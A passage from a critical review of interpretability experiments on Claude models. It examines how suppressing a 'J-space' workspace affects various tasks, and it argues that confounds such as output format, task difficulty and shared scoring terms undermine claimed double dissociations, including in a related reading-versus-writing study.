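The swap did not move the line breaks when the model continued the text, but this adds little because the J-space contained almost no numbers to swap. More importantly, the model still placed its line breaks correctly. It must have represented line length in a form the J-lens cannot read, then made it available in another form when a question required it. This result, from 11 passages, is the study's best evidence that automatic and reportable processing use different representations of the same information.

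### Suppressing the J-space

The broadest experiment suppressed the J-space. At each position in a range of layers, the researchers removed the hidden state's components along its ten most active J-lens vectors. They kept any vector whose token was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would not just block the model's next word. They tested Sonnet 4.5 this way on 14 tasks.

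The model could still write fluent text, judge whether a sentence was grammatical, identify sentiment, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero under the heaviest suppression. It also did much worse at analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher, falling well below an intact Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that complex reasoning depends on the J-space while much automatic processing does not.

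This is only half of a double dissociation, and the affected tasks may be more fragile. A two-step question fails if either step fails, whereas a sentiment classifier can still choose correctly between "positive" and "negative" after a lot of damage. A random-direction control cannot make the tasks equally difficult.

Output format is a more obvious confound. Performance held up only on tasks where the model chooses an option, gives a label or copies words from a passage, and it fell mostly on tasks where the model must produce its own answer. It fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, even though many of them need recall more than reasoning, and held up on MMLU even though that test covers difficult academic subjects. J-lens vectors also represent words the model may say several tokens later, and sparing the most likely next tokens does not protect those words. Suppression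 might therefore damage the planning of free text, whether or not the task involves complex reasoning.

A comparison within one benchmark deals with some of these problems. Suppression harmed performance on GSM8K mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. The questions were the same, and writing out the steps requires more free text, so text planning cannot easily explain the difference. This fits the researchers' view that written intermediate results can replace those in the J-space. But working in small steps also makes a problem easier, so fragility could still explain the difference.

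Dehaene and colleagues suggested another test, based on experiments in which people and animals learn to associate events separated by a short delay. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determined the last, with a varying number of distractors between them. Early results suggest that suppressing the J-space harms prediction of the last word across longer gaps, but not when there is no gap. Longer gaps are probably also harder, so difficulty could explain this result as well.

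The researchers also suggest defining automatic processing in language models as processing that is independent of the J-space. That would make the main conclusion true by definition. To test the conclusion, they need to decide which tasks are automatic before measuring the effects of suppression, and they acknowledge that they cannot yet predict whether an arbitrary task is automatic.

### When two scores measure the same thing

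One experiment in the paper appears to show the missing double dissociation. The model read a sentence that implied a concept, such as France, and had to name either that country or a different one. Deleting the J-lens vector for France in the early workspace layers left naming largely intact but made the model fail to avoid the word about five times as often. Deleting it in the late layers made the model worse at naming France but no worse at avoiding it.

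However, both scores come from the probability that the model outputs "France". A high probability counts as success when the task is to name the country and as failure when the task is to avoid naming it. Any intervention that lowers this probability will therefore harm naming and appear to help avoidance. Only the early-layer result is informative, and it concerns two uses of the J-space, not a separation between the J-space and automatic processing.

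Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, encountered a more general version of this problem while trying to test whether reading and writing are separate in language models. In people, some brain injuries destroy reading but spare writing, and others do the reverse. Saldaña Ulloa first compared what the paper calls the model's "reading" code, the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors, with its "writing" code, the matrix that turns final hidden states into output scores. In six Pythia models, the similarity between the two matrices was 0.23 to 0.35, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

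In the behavioural test that came next, the model "comprehended" a word if it gave the word a higher probability than one competitor, and "produced" it if the word was its most likely output. For single tokens, these definitions make half of the double dissociation impossible. A model can never produce a word that it fails to comprehend, because the most likely word in the vocabulary is always more likely than the competitor.

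Saldaña Ulloa then disabled components one at a time and compared the damage to the two abilities, using graded scores. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the log-probabilities of the correct word, its competitor and the model's most likely word:

comprehension = *a* − *b*

production = *a* − *c*

If these are −2, −4 and −1, comprehension is 2 and production is −1. If disabling a component lowers *a* by 3 and leaves the other two terms unchanged, both scores fall by 3, to −1 and −4. They fall together only because both contain *a*, although the result makes the two abilities seem to depend on the same component. In the experiments, changes in *a* alone accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in production damage and 57 per cent in comprehension damage. Removing the shared term eliminated about two thirds of the association between the two kinds of damage, and what remained was barely distinguishable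 from chance.

Saldaña Ulloa also had no fair way to decide whether a component mattered more for one ability than for the other. In GPT-2, the largest production damage was more than 100 times the median, and every linear rescaling tried in the study produced an index that mainly measured how badly removing the component had broken the model. Replacing the damage scores with ranks solved this problem. But differences between ranks cannot exceed 1, and the largest difference expected by chance across hundreds of components was 0.96, so no component could stand out.

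Saldaña Ulloa was right to withdraw the claim that reading and writing fail together. However, the paper's discussion still states that the models show no behavioural dissociation between the two, which the failed tests cannot establish. The conclusion that reading and writing are "not separately addressable at all" at the output is also too strong. The paper shows that scores taken from the same next-token distribution cannot separate them, but scores from tasks with different prompts and different correct answers need not share a term.

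The line-length experiment could provide such tasks. One task would score where the model breaks lines when it continues a passage, and the other would score its answer when asked for a line's length. Damaging the hidden representation of length might harm both, because the J-space probably gets the number from there, so researchers would need to disable the components that use this representation to place line breaks. If that disrupted the breaks but not the reported lengths, and suppressing numbers in the J-space did the reverse, one task being easier to disrupt than the other could not explain both results. Claude would then have separate mechanisms for automatic and reportable uses of the same information in at least one case.
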